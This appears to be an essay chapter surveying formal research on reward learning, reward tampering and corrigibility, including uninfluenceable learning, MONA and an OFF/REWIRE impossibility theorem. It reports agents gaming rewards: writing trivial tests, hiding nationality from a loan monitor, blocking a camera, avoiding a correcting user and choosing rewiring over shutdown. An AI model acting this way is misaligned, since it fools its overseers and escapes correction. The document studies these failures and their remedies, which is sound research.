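The four environments serve as the background noise in a structural causal model, since each one determines what either parent would answer. Let BB and DD each have probability p, and BD and DB each have probability ½ − p. For any p from 0 to ½, each parent says "banker" half the time. The chance that the father would have agreed with the mother is 2p, which ranges from 0 to 1. The child's process is unriggable for every such p but uninfluenceable only for p = ½.

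*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) turns this comparison into a general definition. Two environments are *equivalent* if no agent could tell which one it was in. They are *counterfactually equivalent* if several agents sharing the same environment could not tell either, even by comparing their observations. Sharing an environment means that the same action in the same state has the same result for every agent. For example, two copies of the child could share one world, with one asking the mother and the other asking the father. The copies would always hear the same answer if the parents agree, but would hear different answers half the time if the parents are independent.

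The difference counts as counterfactual only because the model has one question and one answer. If the child could question both parents, the two answers would have a different joint distribution under each prior, and we could use ordinary records to distinguish the priors. Adding a variable can therefore turn a counterfactual claim into a claim about probabilities.

### An uninfluenceable match for every unriggable process

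Theorem 4 of Armstrong and colleagues is a partial converse. For any unriggable process ρ with prior ξ, there is another process ρ′, with a prior ξ′ over a possibly different set of environments, such that

- every observation has the same probability after every history and action under ξ′ as under ξ;
- e_ρ′(hₙ) = e_ρ(hₙ) for every complete history; and
- ρ′ is uninfluenceable for ξ′.

The agreeing parents provide such a match for the child with independent parents, with no change to the learning process. The essay *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives another, in which a ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. The ghost's opinion is a single fact, so the process is uninfluenceable, and the child hears "banker" with the same probability as before.

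The proof uses a different construction that works for every unriggable process. It starts from the average reward function before anything has happened, here ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" shifts this average by ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" shifts it by the same amount in the other direction. The reward function for an environment is the initial average plus the shifts from the answers to every question in that environment, including questions the child never asks. In BB both shifts favour banking, which gives (3/2)R_B − ½R_D. In DD the result is (3/2)R_D − ½R_B, and in the other two environments the shifts cancel.

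With rewards of 10 and 1, BB is worth 14.5, DD is worth −3.5, and the other two environments are worth 5.5 each. If the mother says "banker", the environment is BB or BD, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10, as it should be. The father's unheard answer does not affect this average because, in an unriggable process, the shifts from any question average to zero.

Since the two processes have the same average reward functions and the same probabilities of histories, every policy has the same value under both, so the same policies are best. The theorem does not establish that the original process tracks a fact. In a variant of the example, the independent parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer to follow, and then both answers become visible. A child who sees that the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor" knows that the environment is BD, but has learned R_B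 or R_D depending on the choice. To construct the matching process, the proof adds 12 environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. These impossible environments offset one another, so the probabilities are right under every policy. However, anyone who knows that the parents wrote their answers before the child chose also knows that the counterfactuals in these environments are false.

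The match may also disappear when the agent gets new information. Suppose the child learns from the mother's diary, before asking anyone, that she favours banking. If the parents are independent, asking her now guarantees R_B, while asking the father still gives even odds, so the process becomes riggable. If the parents agree, or if the diary is the ghost's instead, the discovery changes the odds equally for both questions. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* concludes that processes which are unriggable but influenceable depend on a coincidence between probabilities, which true information tends to remove.

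### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still let an agent reverse its goal. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward is 1 if the side it plays wins. Before the toss, the agent can invert the reward, making it 1 if the *other* side wins. With or without the inversion, the learned reward function is equally likely to favour white or black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts its reward and loses.

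Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the counterfactual. In the obvious model, the coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent did before the toss, so inverting reverses the goal in every case and the process is influenceable. In a second model, inverting also makes the coin land the other way. If the coin would otherwise have made the agent play white and want white to win, inverting makes it play black but still want white to win. The goal depends only on how the coin would have landed without the inversion, so the process is uninfluenceable.

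Every policy produces the same probabilities in both models, and the best policy in both is to invert and lose. In the second model, but not the first, losing serves a goal that was settled before the agent acted. Uninfluenceability therefore determines whether we can describe the agent's behaviour as learning a goal and then pursuing it, but it doesn't change what the agent does when the probabilities stay the same.

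### Experiments with a learning agent

A riggable learning process can make an agent do worse under every reward function it might learn. If the parents are opposed and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that any riggable process leads to it after a suitable relabelling of the reward functions. These results compare only the histories that different policies can produce, so they hold under the policy reading.

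The paper also tests the example on a 4-by-3 grid. From the agent's starting point, the father is one square west, the mother two squares east, money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under R_D, and each move subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, its reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D.

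A "standard" agent uses this process. A "counterfactual" agent instead maximizes the reward function that the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. The experimenters treat that reward function as the correct one. Both agents use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The experimenters ran each set-up 1,000 times, with at most ten moves per episode. The table gives the values of the learned policies.

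| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Its own valuation | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer: 5.0 |
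| Always agree | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | Does the same: 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent takes four extra moves to ask a question whose answer it could predict. In the second row, it avoids asking a question because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career.

The last two rows repeat the two-model test. The standard agent learns the same policy in both and values it at 5.2. But if the parents are independent, the mother would have contradicted the father half the time, and in those cases the agent's correct reward is −0.3, which brings the average down to 2.45. This average depends on the experimenters' choice of the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 here too.

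### Making a learning process uninfluenceable

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general repair. The designer chooses a default policy π₀ and defines the correct reward function as the one that the original process would have produced under π₀:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π₀, μ) P(R | hₙ, ρ).

The right side depends on the environment but not on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write the note itself. If its goal is instead the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a note, because the note is no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

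The default policy need not be a good one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people who wear them. It earns 1 for each such drink, and people check the ID of only one guest in a hundred, so it gives everyone a wristband. The repair rewards drinks according to whether the guest *would* have a wristband if the robot had asked for ID. The default policy here is to ask every guest for ID, which would annoy people, and the robot loses 1 each time it asks. But the repaired robot never has to ask, and it gives wristbands and drinks to the guests it believes are old enough.

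This case is easy because a guest's age is settled before the robot acts, and an ID check would certainly reveal it. The child's case is harder. Suppose the default is to ask the mother, but the child has asked the father and heard "doctor". The repaired process assigns probability 1 to R_D if the parents agree, but 1/2 to each reward function if they are independent. The designer therefore needs to know what the mother would have said when the father said "doctor", and the probabilities of her answers don't determine that. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model.

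The convention chosen for the missing counterfactuals can decide, without evidence, whether a process is influenceable. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates bounds on counterfactual probabilities across all the causal models that fit the same transition probabilities. With no further assumptions, the bounds often run from 0 to 1, as they do for the parents. The paper narrows them with a standard assumption called *counterfactual stability*: changing the action changes the outcome only if it makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Both parents say "banker" with the same probability, so under this assumption they must always agree. Armstrong instead translates a decision process into deterministic environments by drawing the result of each action independently, which would make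 the parents' answers independent. With the same data, the child's process is uninfluenceable under counterfactual stability and influenceable under Armstrong's convention.

The repair also depends on where randomness enters the model. Suppose there is a single environment in which a parent, when asked, tosses a coin to choose an answer. This environment is counterfactually equivalent to the one with independent parents. But the child has no unknown fact to learn, so the formula gives ½R_B + ½R_D even after the mother has answered. To avoid this, the designer must first move all the randomness into the starting state. Armstrong proves that this is possible for any finite number of turns. His general construction needs 488,281,250 states for a five-turn example, although a hand-made version needs only eight.

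### Repairs that need less knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic repair that uses only the default policy and the probabilities of observations. It adds a correction to the learned reward function after each action, much as utility indifference does after a button press. If the parents are opposed and the default is to ask the mother, the correction for asking the father is R_B − R_D, so the child ends up with R_B whichever parent it asks. The corrected learning process is unriggable but may still be influenceable. It can also produce reward functions that nobody proposed, such as (3/2)R − ½R′, which penalizes success as measured by R′.

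*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change over time. It says that a policy influences someone's preferences if the probability distribution over those preferences differs from what it would be if the system did nothing. This definition needs only the policy reading and, like unriggability, does not count changes to individual preferences that leave the distribution the same. Suppose half of a system's users would come to prefer banking and half medicine if left alone. If the system reversed every user's preference, the split would still be half and half, so the system would not count as influencing anyone.

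One objective in the paper, *natural shifts*, scores actions by the average of the reward functions that people would have had without the system. For these users the average is ½R_B + ½R_D, so with the rewards from the grid the system would steer everyone into banking. The counterfactual repair is to estimate which career each user would have preferred, but that requires knowledge about individual users that the average doesn't require.

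Neither approach removes every incentive to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he took it up. If the system did nothing, he would keep the ambition and not pursue it. A system that maximizes the reward function he would have without its influence therefore pushes him into a life he comes to dislike. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

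### Is there a fact to learn?

Uninfluenceability assumes that the environment contains a fact that the learned reward can depend on. In a discussion of the essay *Uninfluenceable agents*, one commenter argued that people's values about the long-term future don't exist at the start, because people construct them by reflecting over time. Another replied that the values are already implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain runs. If the first commenter is right, the nearest thing to such a fact is what the person *would* conclude under some default process of reflection, and someone has to choose that process. The essay's author expected this choice to matter little for narrow goals but a great deal for ambitious ones.

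The repair also limits what people can do once the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and O'Rourke consider their version of the repair unsuitable when people want actual control over the agent. Suppose the manager of the concert venue takes a wristband away from an adult who has had too much to drink. The repaired robot would keep serving that guest, because an ID check at the door would have earned them a wristband.

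## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward

Even when designers have written down the reward they want, an agent may be able to raise its score by interfering with the machinery that calculates it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended, and describe several ways an agent could break the link between them:

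- **Tampering with the reward function.** The agent changes the program that computes its reward, or that program's output. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
- **Tampering with feedback.** The agent interferes with how people train or update the reward function. If its manufacturer sends updates over a wireless link, for example, it could write an update of its own that always gives the maximum reward.
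- **Tampering with inputs.** The agent leaves the reward function alone but feeds it false information. A self-driving car could exploit a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination.

An agent can also get unintended reward without tampering. If the reward function mistakenly gives a high reward to the wrong state, an agent that goes there is exploiting a design error.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want only the diamonds. The reward at time t is

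Rₜ = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area).

The two reward parameters start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Each has its own tile on the grid and flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on that tile. A user stands on the way to the goal and corrects both parameters if the agent walks past the user.

Let Sₜ be the state of the grid, Aₜ the agent's action and Θₜ the pair of parameters at time t. An ordinary agent maximizes the reward it will observe, the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times. Its best plan is to avoid the user, flip the diamond parameter to +1, and collect both rocks and diamonds. The diagram contains the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on its own reward function.

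### Optimizing the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. At time k, the agent scores every future state with the parameters it has now:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

*Current-reward-function optimization* removes the arrows from later parameters to the rewards, so flipping a parameter no longer raises the score directly. But the agent will choose its later actions using its later parameters, so the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ remains. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its parameters unchanged. On the grid, it gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the parameter tiles.

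A second version also removes the arrow Θ₂ → A₂. The agent plans as though its present parameters will govern all its later actions, although they may change. Because of this false prediction, it has no reason to avoid the user or visit the parameter tiles. It sets out to gather rocks, passes the user on the way, accepts the correction, and then gathers diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

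### Learned rewards and false observations

Two other designs use uninfluenceable learning. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback only as evidence about it. The designer has to specify how feedback relates to intentions, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn the relation. The *counterfactual* design is the default-policy repair described earlier, with a safe policy as the default, such as walking to the user and staying there. Both designs can still give the agent an incentive to gather information, which could lead it to interrogate people by force.

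A second grid illustrates tampering with inputs. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like taping a picture to a camera lens. An ordinary agent adds four fake diamonds and walks to the goal.

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that reward should depend on the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that has taped up a picture can still believe that there is no diamond behind it. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. If one predictive model represents 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and its replacement represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour after the change. As before, an agent may have an incentive to preserve its predictive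 model if it takes such changes into account, but not if it ignores them.

| Design | Arrow it removes | Behaviour on the grid | Incentive that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, changes considered | Later reward functions to rewards | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | To preserve the reward function |
| Current reward function, changes ignored | Also later reward functions to later actions | Passes the user, then gathers diamonds | None on the reward function |
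| Direct learning | User's feedback to rewards | Goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds | To make the feedback more informative |
| Counterfactual reward function | Actual reward function to rewards | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | To learn what the safe policy would have led to |
| Belief-based reward | Observations directly to rewards | Can gather real diamonds despite the fake ones | To preserve the predictive model, unless the agent ignores changes to it |

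### What a missing arrow has to mean

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* notes that an earlier treatment of tampering, based on ordinary causal graphs, needed separate theorems to establish incentives, whereas we can read them from an influence diagram. Every safety claim then depends on the arrows that the designer leaves out of the diagram. Designers can remove an arrow into the reward by changing what the agent maximizes, but this does not remove arrows between other parts of the world.

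For current-reward-function optimization, Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions about missing arrows:

- The reward function is *state-based*. The score of a future state doesn't depend on the parameters at that future time. The designer can ensure this by writing the objective that way.
- The reward function is *uninformative*. Given the state and action, the parameters say nothing more about the next state: P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Θ₁, …, Θₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ). Only the version that considers changes needs this.
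- The reward function is *private*. It has no direct effect on the state, so the diagram has no arrow from Θ to S.

The second assumption equates conditional probabilities. The third assumption seems to amount to much the same thing if we read its missing arrow as a conditional independence. But privacy has to mean that changing the parameters, with everything else held fixed, would not change the state.

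The difference matters in a variant of the first grid. Suppose the user is away, and the agent decides once whether to step on the diamond tile. If it does, the diamond parameter flips to +1 and a trader puts two extra rocks in the goal area. In one model, the trader responds to a bell that the tile rings. In the other, the trader inspects the agent's reward function and adds the rocks if the agent values diamonds.

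Both models give the same joint distribution under every policy. In both, the action determines the parameter, so the rocks are independent of the parameter given the action, and a graph without an arrow from Θ to S factorizes the distribution correctly. The agent currently values rocks, so it steps on the tile in both models, but it has an incentive to change its reward function only in the inspection model. If someone locked the parameters, the agent would still gain by stepping on the tile in the bell model, but not in the inspection model. The claim that an agent has no incentive to tamper therefore needs the interventional reading, with interventions on the reward function.

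Records might distinguish the models if the tile sometimes failed to flip the parameter. In the inspection model, the rocks would then not arrive either. But a power cut that disabled both the tile and the bell would produce the same pattern in the bell model.

The interventional reading is enough for missing arrows *out of* the reward function. The incentive is a difference in expected reward, which is zero if setting the parameters never changes the probabilities of later states. Missing arrows *into* a variable can require more, as in the earlier lock-and-key example. Direct learning and belief-based rewards rely on similar privacy assumptions about the user's feedback and the predictive model. Even stating the objective of the counterfactual design requires the counterfactual reading.

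The trader also shows how a guarantee can fail when the diagram omits a path. A designer who doesn't know that the trader inspects reward functions would leave out the arrow from Θ to S, and correctly prove from that diagram that an agent that ignores changes has no incentive to flip its parameters. In the real environment, the path A₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃ gives the agent an incentive worth two rocks. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. According to *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, research on reward tampering often assumes that there is no arrow from Θ to S.

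### Tampering without an incentive

In the bell model, the agent has no incentive to change its reward function, but it does so every time as a side effect of getting the rocks. The same could happen in the original grid if the diamond tile lay on the shortest route to the rocks. An agent that ignores changes would walk over the tile and flip the parameter, because the change makes no difference to its plan, which is also why it accepts the user's correction. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

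*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* compares the problem to the difference between safety and security in computing. Requiring people to type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a code repository prevents accidents but does not stop anyone who wants to delete it. An agent with no incentive to tamper with its reward function could still change it by accident, so the function must also be stable, like the delicate variables discussed earlier. Stability is plausible for a program behind such a prompt but not for a tile in a corridor. The paper calls proving stability an open challenge.

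### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives early actions credit for later rewards, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick in one step and profit from it in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*. Their method trains each action a in state s only on

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The optimization is short-sighted, or myopic, but the approval looks ahead.

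The theorem applies the graphical test for instrumental control incentives. An agent trained this way can have an incentive to control the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. It has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because later rewards are not part of the utility for this action and no path leads from later states to anything in that utility. The agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer.

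The experiments compare this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. Two of them use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent.

- **Writing code.** The agent writes ten tests for a programming problem, earning reward if they are valid and correct, and then writes code that has to pass them. Asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent learned to write the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across the experiment, it earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
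- **Judging loans.** The agent summarizes a loan application and then decides from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the correct decision matches the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor rarely noticed.
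- **Blocking a camera.** On a small grid, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In the loan experiment, even decisions based only on cash flow would match nationality 70 per cent of the time, so a correlation between decisions and nationality could not prove that the agent used nationality. The experimenters therefore changed the nationality on each application and nothing else. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

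The theorem also requires that no arrow run from later outcomes to the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested a setup with such an arrow by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from the agent's summary and using that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though its training was still myopic.

The theorem needs the interventional reading, as two models show. Suppose each action determines its outcome. In one model, the overseer predicts the outcome perfectly and approves the action accordingly. In the other, the overseer waits to see the outcome and scores that. The approvals are the same, so the two models have the same joint distribution under every policy. But only the second gives the agent an incentive to control later states.

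The agent also behaves the same way under both overseers, so removing the arrow isn't enough to prevent hacking. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best future reward attainable, a MONA agent does as well as an ordinary agent with an optimal policy. If the reward function counts a hack as success, this approval would lead the MONA agent to the same hack as the ordinary agent. The protection depends on overseers approving only plans they understand and want. In the paper's example, an overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

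The method does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that looks up the expected test answers. An agent may also take the first step of a longer hack because that step happens to earn approval. And the method can rule out good strategies that overseers don't understand, such as move 37 that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol.

### Consequence-invariance

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a system that only answers questions. Its predictor Q estimates the probability of a statement y given x, and is trained to match the Bayesian posterior obtained by conditioning a prior P₀ on a fixed dataset D. Answers can affect the world once people act on them, so the paper prohibits any training signal that favours a predictor because of the effects its answers would have.

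*Consequence-invariance* makes this precise. Let σ be any relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The exact posterior satisfies this condition. Since σ leaves the data alone and preserves the prior,

P₀(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σx ∧ σy ∧ D) / P₀(σx ∧ D) = P₀(y | x, D).

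A partly trained predictor will usually violate the condition, because its errors are uneven. The paper therefore requires the training process to be invariant, meaning that an update from Q to Q′ must be as likely as the corresponding update from σQ to σQ′. Rewarding one of two equally accurate predictors for causing a preferred outcome would break this symmetry, because swapping the outcomes would reverse the preference.

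One example is a number z that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability of an upward move between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true probability, so the predictor could steer z while making perfectly accurate predictions. Swapping up and down preserves the prior, so an invariant predictor that gives an upward move probability 0.6 at z = −3 must give it 0.4 at z = 3. At z = 0 it must give 0.5, so it can't push z towards 5 from every starting point. It can still push z towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

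The invariance condition is a symmetry of probabilities, but the argument also assumes that deployed answers cannot influence the training data. Suppose a forecast of a share price always matches the price in the dataset. The forecaster may have copied a price that was already settled, or traders may have moved the price to match the forecast. Both explanations fit the same joint distribution, but only in the second can training favour a forecast because of what it caused. The factorization reading is therefore too weak to express the assumption, but the policy reading is enough, because the explanations differ in what would happen if the forecaster published something else. The policy reading also covers the paper's definitions of harm, since their interventions act only on the predictor's own answers.

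Bengio and colleagues also address harm that arises by accident. They call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind a safety filter would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers. Under their assumptions, the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step is at most

C_bad · R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized predictors with similar training loss. C_bad is an upper bound on how much training can multiply that share. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect C_bad to be small, but the paper does not prove that it is.

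The paper illustrates why R_shell might be tiny with the example of a chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the predictor misjudged 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had probability 1/100 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and the real probability could be far higher, because a predictor that underestimates the risk of one kind of message may do so with every user.

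## Markov decision processes: transition probabilities that stand for interventions

Many alignment theorems are stated without a causal graph, in terms of a *Markov decision process*. This consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). These are written like ordinary conditional probabilities, but P(s′ | s, a) stands for the probability of moving to state s′ if an intervention sets the action to a in state s.

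### What the bar means

An ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is the joint probability of x and y divided by the probability of x, so it is defined only if x has a probability. In a decision process, an action has no probability until the agent adopts a policy. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that control engineers treat actions as labels on a family of distributions. An engineer who "conditions" on an action is choosing one member of that family. Bareinboim and colleagues make this explicit by writing the transition probability as P(s′ | s, do(a)).

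Once the agent has a policy π, the probability of a whole history is

P_π(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) = P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

This is the product formula for influence diagrams, in which only the agent's own factors change with π. A theorem about the best policy in a decision process therefore assumes the policy reading, usually without mentioning it. The same is true of the condition for unriggable learning. Neither assumes anything about the effects of setting the states directly. The switch and the indicator from the earlier light example would give the same table.

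The notation is harmless when an agent learns by trial and error. If the agent chooses actions using only the current state and its own randomness, the frequency of s′ after action a in state s is also the probability of s′ when the agent sets a. The frequency and the probability can differ when someone else chose the actions.

### An impossibility theorem with OFF and REWIRE

Aran Nayebi's theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* is an example of a result that looks purely probabilistic. It concerns decision processes in which the agent may not see the full state and instead holds a belief b, a probability distribution over states. Each process has three special elements:

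- an action OFF, which leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0;
- an action REWIRE, which replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄ that is more than twice the largest genuine reward; and
- a set of catastrophic states that people consider bad but that give the agent positive rewards.

The theorem is that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' corrigibility criteria in every such process if the agent maximizes the discounted sum of that reward.

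The proof compares the values Q*(b, a), the most the agent can expect to earn if it holds belief b and begins with action a. OFF has a value of 0, so the agent won't choose it if anything else has a positive value. REWIRE has a value of

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1 − γ),

which is higher than the value of any plan without it. For example, if genuine rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.9 and r̄ is 3, then OFF is worth 0, honest work at most 10, and REWIRE 30. In a third step, the proof adds a state with reward r̄/2 that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and concludes that the agent will cause the catastrophe. This step works only if REWIRE is out of reach, since r̄ is better than r̄/2, but the first two steps already conflict with the criteria.

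The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the reward after OFF is 0 and that the agent values rewired rewards as highly as genuine ones. An agent that scores the future with its current reward function, as in the designs against tampering, would see no gain in REWIRE.

The policy reading is enough for this theorem. Q*(b, a) depends only on the agent's belief and on the probabilities of later observations and rewards under each policy. The agent sets only its actions, and it updates its belief by ordinary conditioning on what it observes. Suppose REWIRE overwrites the reward program in one model, and in another sends r̄ down a wire that bypasses the unchanged program. Restoring the program would stop r̄ only in the first model. But the two models give the same rewards under every policy, so the agent chooses REWIRE in both. The theorem also holds when the environment depends on the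 whole history, because the proof uses only the rewards that follow OFF or REWIRE.

The factorization reading is too weak to support the proof. The only records of REWIRE might come from a technician who ran it on machines already due for a permanent upgrade to r̄. In these records, permanently high rewards follow every use of REWIRE, just as they would if REWIRE caused them. But an agent that ran REWIRE on a machine not due for the upgrade would gain nothing, so the second step of the proof would fail. The hypothesis that REWIRE replaces later rewards must therefore be read as a claim about what happens when the agent chooses REWIRE.

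### Transition tables from confounded logs

The technician's records are an example of confounding. In the simplest version, a hidden fair coin W determines both the logged action and the reward (a = W and r = W). In the log, P(r=1 | a=1) is 1. But W is still a fair coin when an agent sets the action, so P(r=1 | do(a=1)) is 0.5. An agent that used the log as its transition table would expect a reward of 1 each round from always choosing action 1, but its average reward would be 0.5. If the action had determined the reward, with r = a, the log would look the same and the agent's expectation would be correct.

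In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where the worse of two treatments has the higher recovery rate in the log. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers if their age is below 0.4 with treatment 0, or below 0.4 − η with treatment 1, where η is between 0 and 0.4. Treatment 0 is therefore better, but everyone who receives it is too old to recover, so its recovery rate in the log is 0.

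*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses the same example and explains that the reversal occurs because the two groups of patients in the log differ in age, whereas setting the treatment does not change the population's ages.

The other example is an inventory that is either full or empty. Each day the manager sees the stock and decides whether to reorder. On 90 per cent of days, an unrecorded operating error flips the manager's decision and also affects the day's profit and the next day's stock. If the inventory is empty and the manager doesn't reorder, there was no error that day. An agent that decides not to reorder can't infer this from its own decision, because that decision doesn't depend on the error.

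| Probability | In the log | When the agent sets the action |
|---|---|---|
| Coin: reward after action 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clinic: recovery with treatment 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Clinic: recovery with treatment 1, for η = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Inventory: full tomorrow if empty today and nobody reorders | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Inventory: profit today if empty and nobody reorders | 0.1 | 0.82 |

In the inventory log, the chance of a profit is 0.1 regardless of the stock and the decision. With a discount factor of 0.9, someone who planned from the log would conclude that every policy is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. The manager does earn 1, but the best policy has a 0.82 chance of a profit every day and is worth 8.2.

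Both columns of the table satisfy the mathematical definition of a decision process. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that the standard definition can represent either kind of distribution, but only one at a time. A theorem about optimal policies holds for both columns, but only the second describes what an agent could achieve. The same caution applies when someone extracts a world model from an agent's behaviour and uses it to predict the effects of actions.

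### How large the error is

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) measures this error in language-model agents that coordinate several modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. An agent may have seen many payment updates followed by shipments and still predict the wrong result when it changes a payment itself.

Their first theorem concerns the best possible predictor f of the next state x′, learned from unlimited logs by minimizing squared error. When the agent sets an action a in state x, the predictor's expected squared error is at least the average of

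‖E[x′ | x, do(a)] − f(x, a)‖².

In the hidden coin example, the predicted reward after action 1 is 1, while the correct average is 0.5, so the bound is 0.25. The actual squared error is 0.5. Half of this error comes from the coin's randomness and would remain even if the prediction were the correct average. The other half comes from confounding, and more logs of the same kind would not reduce it.

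A second theorem describes how the error spreads through a linear system of modules. If the first module's prediction is off by a vector v, and a matrix T gives that module's total effect on a later one, then the error adds ‖Tv‖² to the later module's expected squared error. T is the sum of the effects along every directed path between the two modules, so the error can grow, shrink or cancel out.

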